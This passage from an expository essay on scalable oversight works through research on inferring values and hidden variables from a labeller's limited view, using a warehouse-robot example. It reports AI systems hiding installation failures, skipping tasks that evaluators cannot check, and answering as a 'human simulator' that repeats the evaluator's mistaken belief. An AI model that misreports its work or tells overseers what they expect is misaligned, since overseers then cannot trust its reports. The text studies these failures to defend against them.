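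The criterion uses only the graph, but the data can sometimes make imitation possible when the graph alone rules it out. In warehouse 1, the camera shows that the driver takes every red crate elsewhere and puts every other crate beside the heater. A robot that copies this pattern does what the driver does with each crate, so it produces the same outcome, although it has learned about colour instead of solvent. In warehouse 2, the image contains no feature like colour that the robot could use instead. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extends this work to links that disappear in some contexts. For example, a crate's contents have no effect on fires while the heater is off.

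The overseer may still notice that something is missing, because the driver treats crates with identical features differently. If two drivers placed the same crates independently and often agreed, that would be evidence that they weren't choosing at random, as with the two officers' labels.

### Values or errors

Two drivers could agree because they share a mistaken belief, such as the belief that dented crates are a fire risk. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), argue that behaviour alone can never settle this kind of question. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour π:

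p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the policy π, and many pairs of a goal and a way of acting on it produce the same policy. A driver who always keeps dented crates away from the heater may be rational and value keeping them away. The driver may instead want the crates beside the heater but be so irrational that they always do the opposite of what would achieve this. Or the driver may have no goal and follow a fixed habit.

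Armstrong and Mindermann prove that favouring the simplest explanation of people's behaviour isn't enough to identify their values, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits. An observer therefore needs assumptions about how people's values relate to their actions, and more demonstrations cannot supply these.

Most IRL researchers respond by assuming that the expert plans with some randomness. Cao and colleagues, for instance, assume an expert who chooses better actions more often, and Liu, Xu and colleagues note that this kind of randomness can represent bounded rationality. Rolland and colleagues concede that real people do not follow this idealised model, but show that their results hold for a wider class of noisy planners. Assuming randomness is a reasonable way to allow for slips, but it does not cover a false belief about dents, which leads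 to the same mistake every time.

Another response is to treat the values as known and infer the errors. The earlier study of cooks who confused salt with sugar did this, since its observer already knew the recipe. An overseer who already counts fires as harm is in a similar position. The overseer can use the drivers' behaviour to choose which crates to investigate, and use records of fires to check whether dented crates burn more often than others.

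These responses do not refute the argument, because they add assumptions or other evidence, as Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must. How much the argument matters depends on what the overseer already knows about harm. With fires, the open question is a factual one about causes. If drivers follow a habit and the overseer doesn't know what harm it might prevent, the overseer has no obvious record to check, and the habit could be a precaution or a mistake.

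## What can be learned when the labeller cannot see the variable?

A labeller's judgements can depend on beliefs, just as a driver may avoid dented crates because of a false belief. Suppose a warehouse has two suppliers, and its robot has a gas sensor that detects solvent. The labeller is a safety officer who has no sensor and sees only which supplier sent a crate and where the robot put it. The officer believes that 30% of the first supplier's crates hold solvent.

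Let a be the value the officer would give to a harmless crate beside the heater, and b the value of a solvent crate there. Any crate at the far end is worth 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a = 1 and b = −1. When the officer judges a heater placement for the first supplier, the expected value is

0.7a + 0.3b = 0.4.

Lang and colleagues model this kind of labeller. After an observation o, the labeller gives each possible episode s a probability B(s | o). The belief matrix B collects these probabilities, with a row for each observation and a column for each episode. If G(s) is the true return of episode s, the labeller's expected return after o is

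(BG)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s),

and the labeller prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β((BG)(o) − (BG)(o′))). With β = 1, the officer prefers the heater to the far end in 60% of comparisons. The belief can be any probability distribution, so the officer may be badly wrong about how many crates hold solvent.

### Training that ignores the belief

Standard reward modelling assumes that the labeller saw everything. It would give a reward of 0.4 for placing any of the first supplier's crates beside the heater, whatever the gas sensor detected. A robot trained on this reward would put the solvent crates there too. The officer overestimates the value of placing solvent crates beside the heater by 1.4 points and underestimates the value of placing harmless ones there by 0.6.

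Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average return in the labeller's eyes. Let E⁺ be the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose a policy looks better to the labeller than the truly best policy but has a lower true return. Its apparent return minus its true return is then larger than the best policy's, so the overestimate E⁺ must be higher, the underestimate E⁻ must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better while increasing the overestimate, and overjustification when a policy reduces the underestimate while lowering its true return. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks optimal to the labeller but isn't must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly optimal policy that doesn't look optimal.

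One of their examples shows both. An AI has installed the programming language Python and can also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The user reads only the log, which by default records failures but not successes. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the AI may have installed it or may not have tried. The AI can also choose verbose logging, which records successes but clutters the log. Compared with installing only Python, installing NumPy is worth 5 points with default logging and 4 with verbose logging, and a failed attempt is worth −1. Half of all attempts succeed.

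| What the AI does after installing Python | True average | Average for a user who thinks silence means success 90% of the time | Average for a user who thinks so 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting user rewards the AI most for skipping the job, which is deceptive inflation. The suspicious user rewards verbose logging, which is overjustification because the AI gives up half a point of true value to prove that it did the work.

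More suspicion therefore doesn't always help. In the other example, the AI has installed graphics drivers and can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. It can also discard error messages. Drivers alone are worth 1 point, a success 11, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. A user who sees no mention of CUDA and thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure values that log at −2, so the AI scores 2 points more by hiding a failure than by showing it. Hiding no longer raises its score once the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above five in six. But if only one attempt in ten succeeds, the best choice is to stop after the drivers, and a user who thinks there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure would value the resulting log at −4.4. The AI then attempts the installation anyway, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

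Lang and colleagues trained policies on simulated feedback for a range of penalties and beliefs. The behaviour switched exactly where they had calculated in the CUDA problem, and in all but four cases in the NumPy problem. Both problems are tiny and artificial, but the researchers also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models trained on human feedback can mislead evaluators who have limited time.

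### What labels determine if the belief is known

Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much the labels reveal when the overseer knows the belief matrix and uses it to interpret them.

As with a labeller who sees everything, the choice probabilities fix the expected returns BG up to an added constant, provided that β is known. If another return function G̃ produces the same choices, then BG̃ = BG + c for some constant c. Each row of B sums to 1, so B leaves constants unchanged, and

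B(G̃ − G − c) = 0.

The difference G̃ − G − c therefore belongs to the kernel of B, the set of functions that B maps to zero. These are changes in value whose average under the labeller's beliefs is always zero.

A second condition narrows the possibilities. The return of an episode is a sum of rewards for its states, possibly with later rewards discounted. Write Γ for the matrix that turns rewards into returns, and im Γ for its image, the set of returns that some reward function can produce. G and G̃ both belong to this set. So does any constant, because one can give every state the same reward. The difference must therefore belong to it as well, which gives

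G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

Conversely, adding any such G′ changes no choice probability. Lang and colleagues call this intersection the ambiguity. The labels determine the return function up to a constant if and only if the ambiguity contains only zero.

With one supplier, the officer's judgements show only that 0.7a + 0.3b = 0.4. The true values (1, −1) satisfy this equation, but so do (0.4, 0.4) and (−0.5, 2.5). Under the second pair, solvent makes no difference, and under the third, the robot should prefer to put solvent crates beside the heater. The pairs differ by multiples of (−3, 7), whose average under the belief (0.7, 0.3) is zero.

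Now suppose the officer believes that 60% of the second supplier's crates hold solvent. Judgements about those crates add the equation

0.4a + 0.6b = −0.2,

and only (1, −1) satisfies both. The robot can then use its gas sensor to put harmless crates beside the heater and solvent crates elsewhere, although the officer never knew what any crate held.

This works only if a and b are the same for both suppliers. The condition on im Γ ensures this when "solvent crate beside the heater" is a single state with a single reward. If one supplier's solvent could be more dangerous than the other's, the two equations would have three unknowns. The judgements would then also fit values of 0.4 for harmless crates, 0.4 for the first supplier's solvent and −0.6 for the second's, so the robot might put the first supplier's solvent beside the heater.

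The overseer must also know the officer's beliefs. Otherwise, the same judgements could come from an officer who is certain that the first supplier never sends solvent and the second always does, with a = 0.4 and b = −0.2. The overseer could ask the officer how likely each crate is to hold solvent, but someone must first think of solvent as a possibility. The belief matrix already has separate columns for episodes with and without solvent. The theorem shows when the overseer can learn from labels how bad a known possibility is, but it doesn't show how to discover one that nobody has listed.

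### One installation with ambiguity and one without

In the NumPy example, the overseer can identify the return function even though the log is ambiguous. The user can compare doing nothing with a failed attempt at the start, which shows how much a failure lowers the return. Adding that amount to the value of "Python installed, then NumPy failed" gives the value of Python alone. The user's value for a log that doesn't mention NumPy is a weighted average of the values of Python alone and a quiet success. The weights are known, so the overseer can calculate the value of a quiet success.

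In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. The user's feedback determines only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the user considers them equally likely, the feedback fits the true value of 11 for each, but it also fits a value of 1 for success without suppression and 21 for success with it. Under the second pair of values, suppressing errors appears to be the best policy.

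Lang and colleagues compared standard training with a version that was given the belief matrix. They used a simulated user's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of episodes, and ten training runs all gave the same policy.

| Example | Chance of success | User's belief about a silent log | Standard training | Training that knows the belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors | Installs openly |
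| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with verbose log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Knowing the labeller's belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard training failed in all four. Only the two NumPy successes follow from the theorem. The return function is ambiguous in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one CUDA success to luck.

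They also construct an example in which a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to a worse policy than the one learned by ignoring the labeller's limited view. So even an overseer who models the labeller's belief correctly needs to check whether the feedback leaves the return function ambiguous and, if it does, choose a policy that is safe under every return function that fits.

### Errors in the assumed belief

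No overseer will know the officer's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors do limited damage if there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the inferred return function G̃ satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q,

where Q depends on the belief matrix and not on the error. Q grows when the matrix is hard to invert, which happens when the labeller holds nearly the same beliefs in every situation.

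The table shows how much this matters for the two suppliers. It gives the values an overseer would infer by assuming that the officer's belief about the first supplier is slightly higher than its true value of 30%, while knowing the belief about the second exactly. The correct values are always a = 1 and b = −1.

| Officer's belief about the second supplier | Overseer assumes 31% for the first | Overseer assumes 33% for the first |
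|---|---|---|
| 60% | a = 1.04, b = −1.03 | a = 1.13, b = −1.09 |
| 32% | a = 1.64, b = −2.36 | a = −0.92, b = 3.08 |

An error of three percentage points hardly matters when the officer's beliefs about the suppliers differ widely, but when those beliefs are almost the same, it reverses the ranking and makes solvent beside the heater look desirable. An overseer should therefore collect labels in situations where the officer's beliefs differ widely.

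The calculation also assumes that the overseer knows what the officer saw. Suppose instead that officers use a test strip whose colour is an imperfect indicator of the contents, and nobody records the colour. Lang and colleagues prove that the labels can still determine the return function if the officer applies Bayes' rule, initially considers every content possible, and sees a noisy version of the truth, meaning that the table of colour probabilities is invertible. They also give an example in which the table is not invertible, shown here with crates.

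| Content | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Batteries | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Water | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Each content has a different mix of colours, so enough strips would identify the contents of any crate. But water's mix is the average of the other two. If the officer starts by thinking the three contents equally likely, adding one point to the values of solvent and batteries and subtracting two from the value of water leaves the officer's expected values unchanged. So no number of labels can determine the three values, even if someone records the colours.

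### Beliefs about features instead of whole episodes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people think about features, such as whether a piece of code contains a security hole, rather than assign a probability to every possible episode in a complex environment. The paper cites a 2017 experiment by Amodei, Christiano and Ray in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. The hand sometimes stopped between the camera and a ball, and evaluators rewarded it because they thought it had grasped the ball. An overseer who knew about this mistake could attribute the reward to grasping, which the evaluators did value.

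In their model, λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is present in episode ξ, and ε(o) lists how strongly the person believes each feature to be present after observing o. R lists how much the person values each feature. The true return and the person's rating are the weighted sums

G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R and G_O(o) = ε(o) · R.

The overseer knows λ and ε but not R. Two versions of R are indistinguishable if their difference R′ satisfies ε(o) · R′ = 0 for every observation. This matters only if R′ also changes the true return of some episode. Lang and Forré write the ambiguity as

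Λ(ker ℰ ∩ V),

where ℰ turns feature values into ratings, Λ turns them into true returns, and V is the set of feature values that the overseer considers possible. The earlier formula with the belief matrix is a special case.

A belief model is complete if this ambiguity is zero. It is enough that the believed features span the true ones, meaning that every λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the vectors ε(o). The same weighted sum of ratings then gives the true return. In the warehouse, the officer's beliefs about the two suppliers are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and a harmless crate has the true features (1, 0). Because

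(1, 0) = 2 × (0.7, 0.3) − (0.4, 0.6),

the value of a harmless crate beside the heater is 2 × 0.4 − (−0.2) = 1.

An overseer who knows the features may need few labels. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories, each with a known mix of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The overseer can calculate from her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 that she values the four features at −2, 2, 1 and −1 respectively. Three stories would be enough if the overseer already knew that Alice's values for scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites.

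In the example closest to the problem of a hidden safety variable, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes that a hole is present, the ratings are consistent with the evaluator placing any value on security holes, even a positive one. Adding a fifth piece of code in which the evaluator notices a hole removes this ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the original hole.

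Labels can therefore reveal how bad a harmful feature is even if labellers often miss it, but only if they sometimes believe it is present. False alarms also help, provided the overseer knows about them. For example, an officer who worries about a crate of water that smells of solvent provides information about how bad solvent would be. If the officer has never suspected solvent, labelling more crates won't provide that information.

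### Belief models that cover the true one

The overseer may not know which features the officer uses. The officer may think of "solvent", for example, while the robot distinguishes acetone from turpentine. Lang and Forré say that one belief model covers another if the first can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the second allows. They prove that a model that covers the true one has at least as much ambiguity. If the covering model is complete, the overseer can use it to infer the correct return function without knowing the true model.

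One way to establish covering is to find a linear translation from the substitute features to the person's features. The same translation must work for what happened and for what the person believes happened. In the warehouse, adding the robot's "acetone" and "turpentine" gives the officer's "solvent". The robot's model must also split the officer's 30% suspicion of solvent between acetone and turpentine.

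This finer description can introduce new ambiguity. If the officer always divides suspicion equally between acetone and turpentine, the ratings depend only on the sum of the two solvents' values. A value of −1 for each fits the ratings, but so does 0 for acetone and −2 for turpentine, which would let the robot put acetone beside the heater. The overseer can rule this out by requiring both solvents to have the same value.

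Lang and Forré work through a similar case with a robot hand and a button on a 2 × 2 grid. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so some scenes look the same as their mirror images. A model that allows a scene and its mirror image to have different rewards is ambiguous. Requiring the same reward for both removes the ambiguity, and the resulting model covers that of an evaluator who never thinks of them as different.

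### Building a covering model from an AI's activations

Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI system, to supply the substitute features. In the warehouse, the overseer would first give the model only what the officer saw, record its activations (the numbers its network computes), and find one weight per activation such that the weighted sums match the officer's ratings. The overseer would then give the model the full record, including the gas sensor, and apply the same weights to the new activations to estimate the true return.

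The weights could fall on whatever activations represent the danger, so nobody would have to name solvent. This is a major advantage over the earlier calculations. Lang and Forré support the idea with research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's activations linearly into features people can interpret.

The hardest part is making the activations match the officer's beliefs. Three ways to do this have been suggested. The simplest is to show the model exactly what the officer saw, in situations where a capable AI can infer no more from it than a person can. Another is to prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator. The third is to use an earlier, less capable version of the model, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as the evaluator.

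The first method can fail even in the simple warehouse, because the model and the officer can draw different conclusions from the same record. Suppose the model has learned that only 5% of the first supplier's crates hold solvent, while the officer believes 30% do. If the model's activations reflect the 5%, the overseer will infer that a solvent crate beside the heater is worth about −0.64 instead of −1.

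The evidence on prompting is mixed. Lang and Forré cite findings that a model's activations can reveal whether a statement is true even when its output is false, so a prompt might change what the model writes without changing its internal features. They also cite a model trained to predict human behaviour in psychology experiments. Its activations helped to predict human brain activity during the same task.

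Completeness may be just as hard to achieve. The officer's records must produce activations varied enough to span those that the full records produce. If the model represents a gas reading differently from a supplier's reputation, no rating of the officer's records will show how much weight the gas reading should get. Comparisons, unlike numerical ratings, also leave an unknown constant. This constant is harmless only if the total feature strength is the same for every record, which is usually not true of activations.

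The theory also requires an AI capable enough to recognise every feature that matters. Lang and Forré give the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a feature that only a vastly superhuman model could recognise. The proposal needs the model to represent the answer in its activations when it reads the question, and even a model that could settle the question through long reasoning might not do this.

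Lang and Forré report no experiments, and related work addresses different questions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) fits rewards to comparisons using beliefs about the hidden state. It computes those beliefs from a learned model of the environment, so it does not test whether a foundation model's activations can match a labeller's mistakes. *RLHS* (2025) uses simulated hindsight to improve feedback from people who must judge behaviour while uncertain about the future.

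Lang and Forré suggest testing the theory directly on simulated evaluators with known features and beliefs. Researchers could then calculate the ambiguity in advance and check whether training fails where the theory predicts. To test the weakest assumption separately, Lang and Forré suggest training a sparse autoencoder on the ordinary model, then applying it to the model prompted to think like an evaluator. If the assumption holds in the warehouse example, the "solvent" feature should match the officer's 30% suspicion even if the unprompted model's estimate is 5%.

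## Can the AI's own model of the world supply the variable?

An overseer can find a "solvent" feature in a robot's activations only if the robot's model of the world contains something that corresponds to solvent. A robot without a gas sensor may have no such variable. If the variable exists, the overseer still has to extract it, either by asking the robot or by reading its activations, and the robot's answers may not reflect it.

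### Carrying a goal over to a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) explains that a goal can lose its meaning when an agent's model of the world changes. For example, an agent that has learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent then has to translate its goal before it can plan, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. A designer could avoid this by defining the goal over sensor readings, which mean the same in any model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world and not the readings, which an agent might manipulate.

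De Blanc's method looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, U(φ(s)) gives the value of a new state s. The map can be probabilistic, so a new state may correspond partly to each of two old ones. A second map, ψ, goes the other way. For each action x, let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the transition probabilities in the old and new models. The method chooses the maps that bring each model as close as possible to simulating the other:

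T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ and T₀ˣ ≈ φ T₁ˣ ψ.

One can translate a new state into the old model, predict the action's effect there and translate the predicted state back. The result should nearly match the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

In a small test, the agent at first believed it was in a corridor with four places, and its goal was to stand at the right-hand end. Its sensor showed only whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor turned out to have five places. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, as one would hope.

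De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large models. It also preserves only distinctions that a goal defined in the old model already makes, so it can't add one the overseer missed. If the overseer's model separates solvent crates from others, the method can match "solvent" with the chemicals that the robot's model predicts will burn. But if the overseer's model has only "crate", a crate of acetone and a crate of water both map to "crate" and get the same value.

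### When two models must share a variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one party's variable must be a function of the other party's, whatever variables the other party uses. In the warehouse, let X₁ be a crate's gas reading and X₂ its shipping papers. The overseer and the robot give every combination of reading and papers the same probability, but they may explain the combinations with different hidden variables. Two conditions on a hidden variable Λ matter:

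- Mediation: once one knows the value λ of the variable, the observations are independent, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the variable, so λ = f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets them. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of distant portions are roughly independent given the temperature.

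They prove that if the robot's variable mediates and the overseer's variable is redundant, the robot's variable determines the overseer's. Suppose it did not, so that one of the robot's categories contained both solvent crates and other crates. Readings and papers would be independent within that category, so some crates would have a reading that indicates solvent and papers that rule it out. This can't happen if each observation reveals the content. Each category must therefore contain only solvent crates or only other crates, so the overseer's "solvent" is a function of the robot's categories, whether the robot sorts crates by chemical or by supplier code.

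Redundancy is also necessary for a guarantee. The robot could use the gas reading itself as its variable, because the reading trivially mediates between itself and the papers. Translation would then work only if the reading alone revealed the overseer's variable. The robot could also use the papers as its variable, so they too must reveal the overseer's variable on their own. So if the overseer's variable mediates, the overseer can be sure of a translation if and only if the variable is also redundant. Requiring mediation excludes useless variables, such as one that has the same value for every crate.

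The conditions may hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Let ε_med be the error in mediation, and let each observation leave at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about the overseer's variable. The robot's variable then leaves at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits. Suppose that 30% of crates hold solvent, the papers are always right and the gas sensor errs on 1% of crates. The sensor leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the content. If the robot's variable mediates perfectly, it leaves at most about 0.15 bits, compared with 0.88 bits for someone who knows only the 30% figure.

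### A variable the robot never needed

The robot may still lack a variable that makes no difference to its predictions. If the robot in warehouse 2 has only a camera and a scale, nothing it records depends on content, so it can predict its records perfectly without a variable for solvent.

Adding records of fires wouldn't be enough if no crate goes beside the heater twice, because a faulty heater would explain the fires equally well. Each crate's contents would affect only one observation, whether there is a fire, so there is no redundancy.

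A second observation that reveals content would change this. If the robot has to predict both gas readings and fires beside the heater, it must account for why crates with high readings are the ones that burn. Any variable that makes readings and fires independent then separates solvent crates from the rest. The overseer could start looking for this variable without the word "solvent", by describing it as "whatever links the gas readings to the fires". The overseer would still have to locate it inside the robot. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two parties still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

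One objection is that people often care about things that no ordinary sensor fully reveals. For example, fumes might slowly damage a worker's lungs but leave only faint traces in any single record. In such cases, redundancy does not hold even approximately.

The assumption of identical predictions is also a serious problem. The error bound covers small failures of mediation and redundancy but does not generally cover small disagreements about the observations. A more capable AI will predict some things better than the overseer, and those are often the cases where the overseer needs its help. The theorem can still be useful, because the parties need to agree about only two observations and each variable has to mediate only in its own party's model. An overseer could therefore look for observations that both parties predict well.

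### The officer's answer or the robot's own

Suppose the robot does have a variable for solvent. The overseer could ask it what a crate holds, but must first train it to answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge, which means training an AI to report the information in its internal model, whatever form that model takes. An AI that learns from a person's feedback might become a direct translator, which reports what its own model represents, or a human simulator, which predicts what the person would conclude from the available evidence and gives that answer. Both give the same answers as long as the person is right.

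*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents the world as a causal model, and the AI's beliefs as a second causal model with the same variables. An answer is truthful if it gives a variable's true value. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the AI's own model, given what the AI observes. A robot that doesn't know its gas sensor has failed may honestly say "no solvent" when solvent is present. Honest and truthful answers coincide if the AI is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, so rewarding true answers looks like a way to produce honesty.

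But the reward depends on what the officer believes. In the paper's model, the AI earns 1 for giving the officer's best guess and 0 for anything else. An AI is robustly capable if it earns as much reward as possible under every distribution in question.

Theorem 5.1 covers officers who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the officer's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose one supplier always leaves solvent off its papers, and the officer relies on the papers. When the robot's sensor detects solvent in one of these crates, answering "solvent" earns 0 and answering "no solvent" earns 1. Every robustly capable robot therefore gives the false answer.

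Random mistakes do less damage. If the officer misreads one set of papers in ten, answering "solvent" for a solvent crate still earns 0.9 on average, so answering honestly is still the best policy.

### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Theorem 5.2 shows that removing every mistake from the training data does not solve the problem if the officer would make mistakes elsewhere. For example, all the papers in training may be correct, but a new supplier may later submit falsified ones.

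| Crate | Gas sensor | Papers | Honest robot's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, in training | Solvent | Solvent | Solvent | Solvent |
| Water, in training | No solvent | No solvent | No solvent | No solvent |
| Solvent, from the new supplier | Solvent | No solvent | Solvent | No solvent |

The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the officer's answer. In training, the same answers achieve both goals, so a robot that always aims to give the officer's answer earns the maximum reward. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable AIs, it may produce any of them, including this one. More correct labels from the same suppliers would not prevent this, just as more labels from warehouse 1 could not refute the colour rule.

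The abstract goes further than the theorem by stating that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI. The theorem applies only to strategies that are indifferent between capable AIs, and it gives no probability that the result will be a simulator. A strategy that usually produced honest AIs would be consistent with the theorem.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the AI share variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This makes their setting easier than the overseer's. They leave open what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable with no counterpart in the AI's model. An overseer who has never heard of solvent could still ask "Will this crate burn?", because the overseer and the AI both have a variable for fire. Fires also provide feedback that doesn't depend on the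 papers. For harms that nobody notices, the officer's belief would again be the only feedback.

### Favouring the honest robot

Even if the indifference premise holds, training could favour honest AIs over simulators. It might do so if networks tend to learn simple functions and reporting one's own model is simpler than modelling an officer as well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its errors, but also points out that systematic errors can be simple enough to learn. If "repeat the papers" is a simpler rule than "combine the gas reading with everything else", a preference for simplicity would favour the simulator.

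Their own method is to describe the evaluator in each training prompt and then, after training, describe a better evaluator than any the model encountered in training. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers then tested the model with a prompt describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

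| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions that did not match the rewards | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine runs. With correct descriptions, six runs learned to follow the description and three did not. The test was also fairly easy, because rejecting wrong answers earned more reward whenever the suggestibility was below 1, so the model had already encountered evaluators who rewarded the truth.

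In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles and then asked it to write for an unbiased evaluator. Correct descriptions raised its even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions prevented only part of the damage.

An overseer could use this method by telling the robot which officers had only the papers and which had opened the crates. The overseer would need to know how the officers' evidence differs, and it would be hard to describe a weakness that nobody has recognised.

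### Predicting the robot from its past actions

An overseer could try to infer the AI's model of the world from its actions instead of relying on its answers. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much this can reveal. They assume that the AI chooses whatever its model predicts will be best, that the observer can see the value of each outcome, and that the AI is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the training environment.

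Suppose a harmless crate beside the heater is worth 1, any crate at the far end 0.5 and a fire 0. After training in warehouse 1, two robots both put red crates at the far end and all others beside the heater, but in one robot's model red paint causes the fires, and in the other's solvent does. The manager then repaints every crate red and tells the robots. The first robot will send every crate to the far end. The second will expect 30% of crates to burn beside the heater, which makes that space worth 0.7 on average, so it will put them all there.

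The observer can calculate how uncertain the prediction is. Let Δ be the average value of the far end minus that of the heater space when every crate is red. The 30% of crates that were already red contribute 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Nobody has seen what happens to the other 70% when they are red, so their contribution could be anything from −0.7 to 0.7. Therefore

−0.55 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.85,

and the observer can't rule out either choice. If 90% of the crates had been red and held solvent from the start, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55, and every robot that fits the records would choose the far end. In the paper's medical example, a drug fixes patients' blood pressure at a level that 40% of them had in training. The AI's preference for one treatment over the other could then lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

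Watching the AI in more environments narrows the range. But if the AI learns that something about the colours has changed without learning what, the observer can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the AI pursues its own goal and the relation between that goal and the observed values is unknown. If there is a partial relation between the two, Bellot and colleagues can still derive bounds, though wider ones. The AI's behaviour also limits how much harm it can believe its decision does compared with an alternative, but doesn't determine the exact amount.

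The repainting would be a useful experiment, because the robot's choice would show which of the two models it has. But an overseer would think of it only if they already suspected that colour mattered.

### Reading the variable from activations

Theorem 5.2 concerns training on behaviour, so an overseer might do better by looking inside the AI. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback with interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. These methods differ in how much the overseer must already know about the variable.

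| Method | What the overseer must supply |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Examples labelled with the variable's value |
| Activation oracle | A question, and ideally a list of possible answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | Nothing about the variable |

A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations. In 2023, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested probes on "quirky" language models, which they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. The probes usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

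Some of this apparently hidden knowledge is visible without looking inside the model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small language models whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time. The researchers then compared a probe with the gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no". They measured both by AUC, the chance that a valid conclusion scores higher than an invalid one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

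| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50.0% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the output scores | 0.887 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after moving the threshold for "yes" | 81.0% | 94.2% |

The output scores contained most of the information, but the small model's threshold for "yes" was far too low. Villuri and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases: the threshold is badly set, only a probe can reach the knowledge, or the knowledge is absent. In a test that required tracking long paths through a grid, the probe scored 0.58 and the output scores 0.54, so there was almost nothing to recover. An overseer should check the output scores before concluding that an AI is hiding something.

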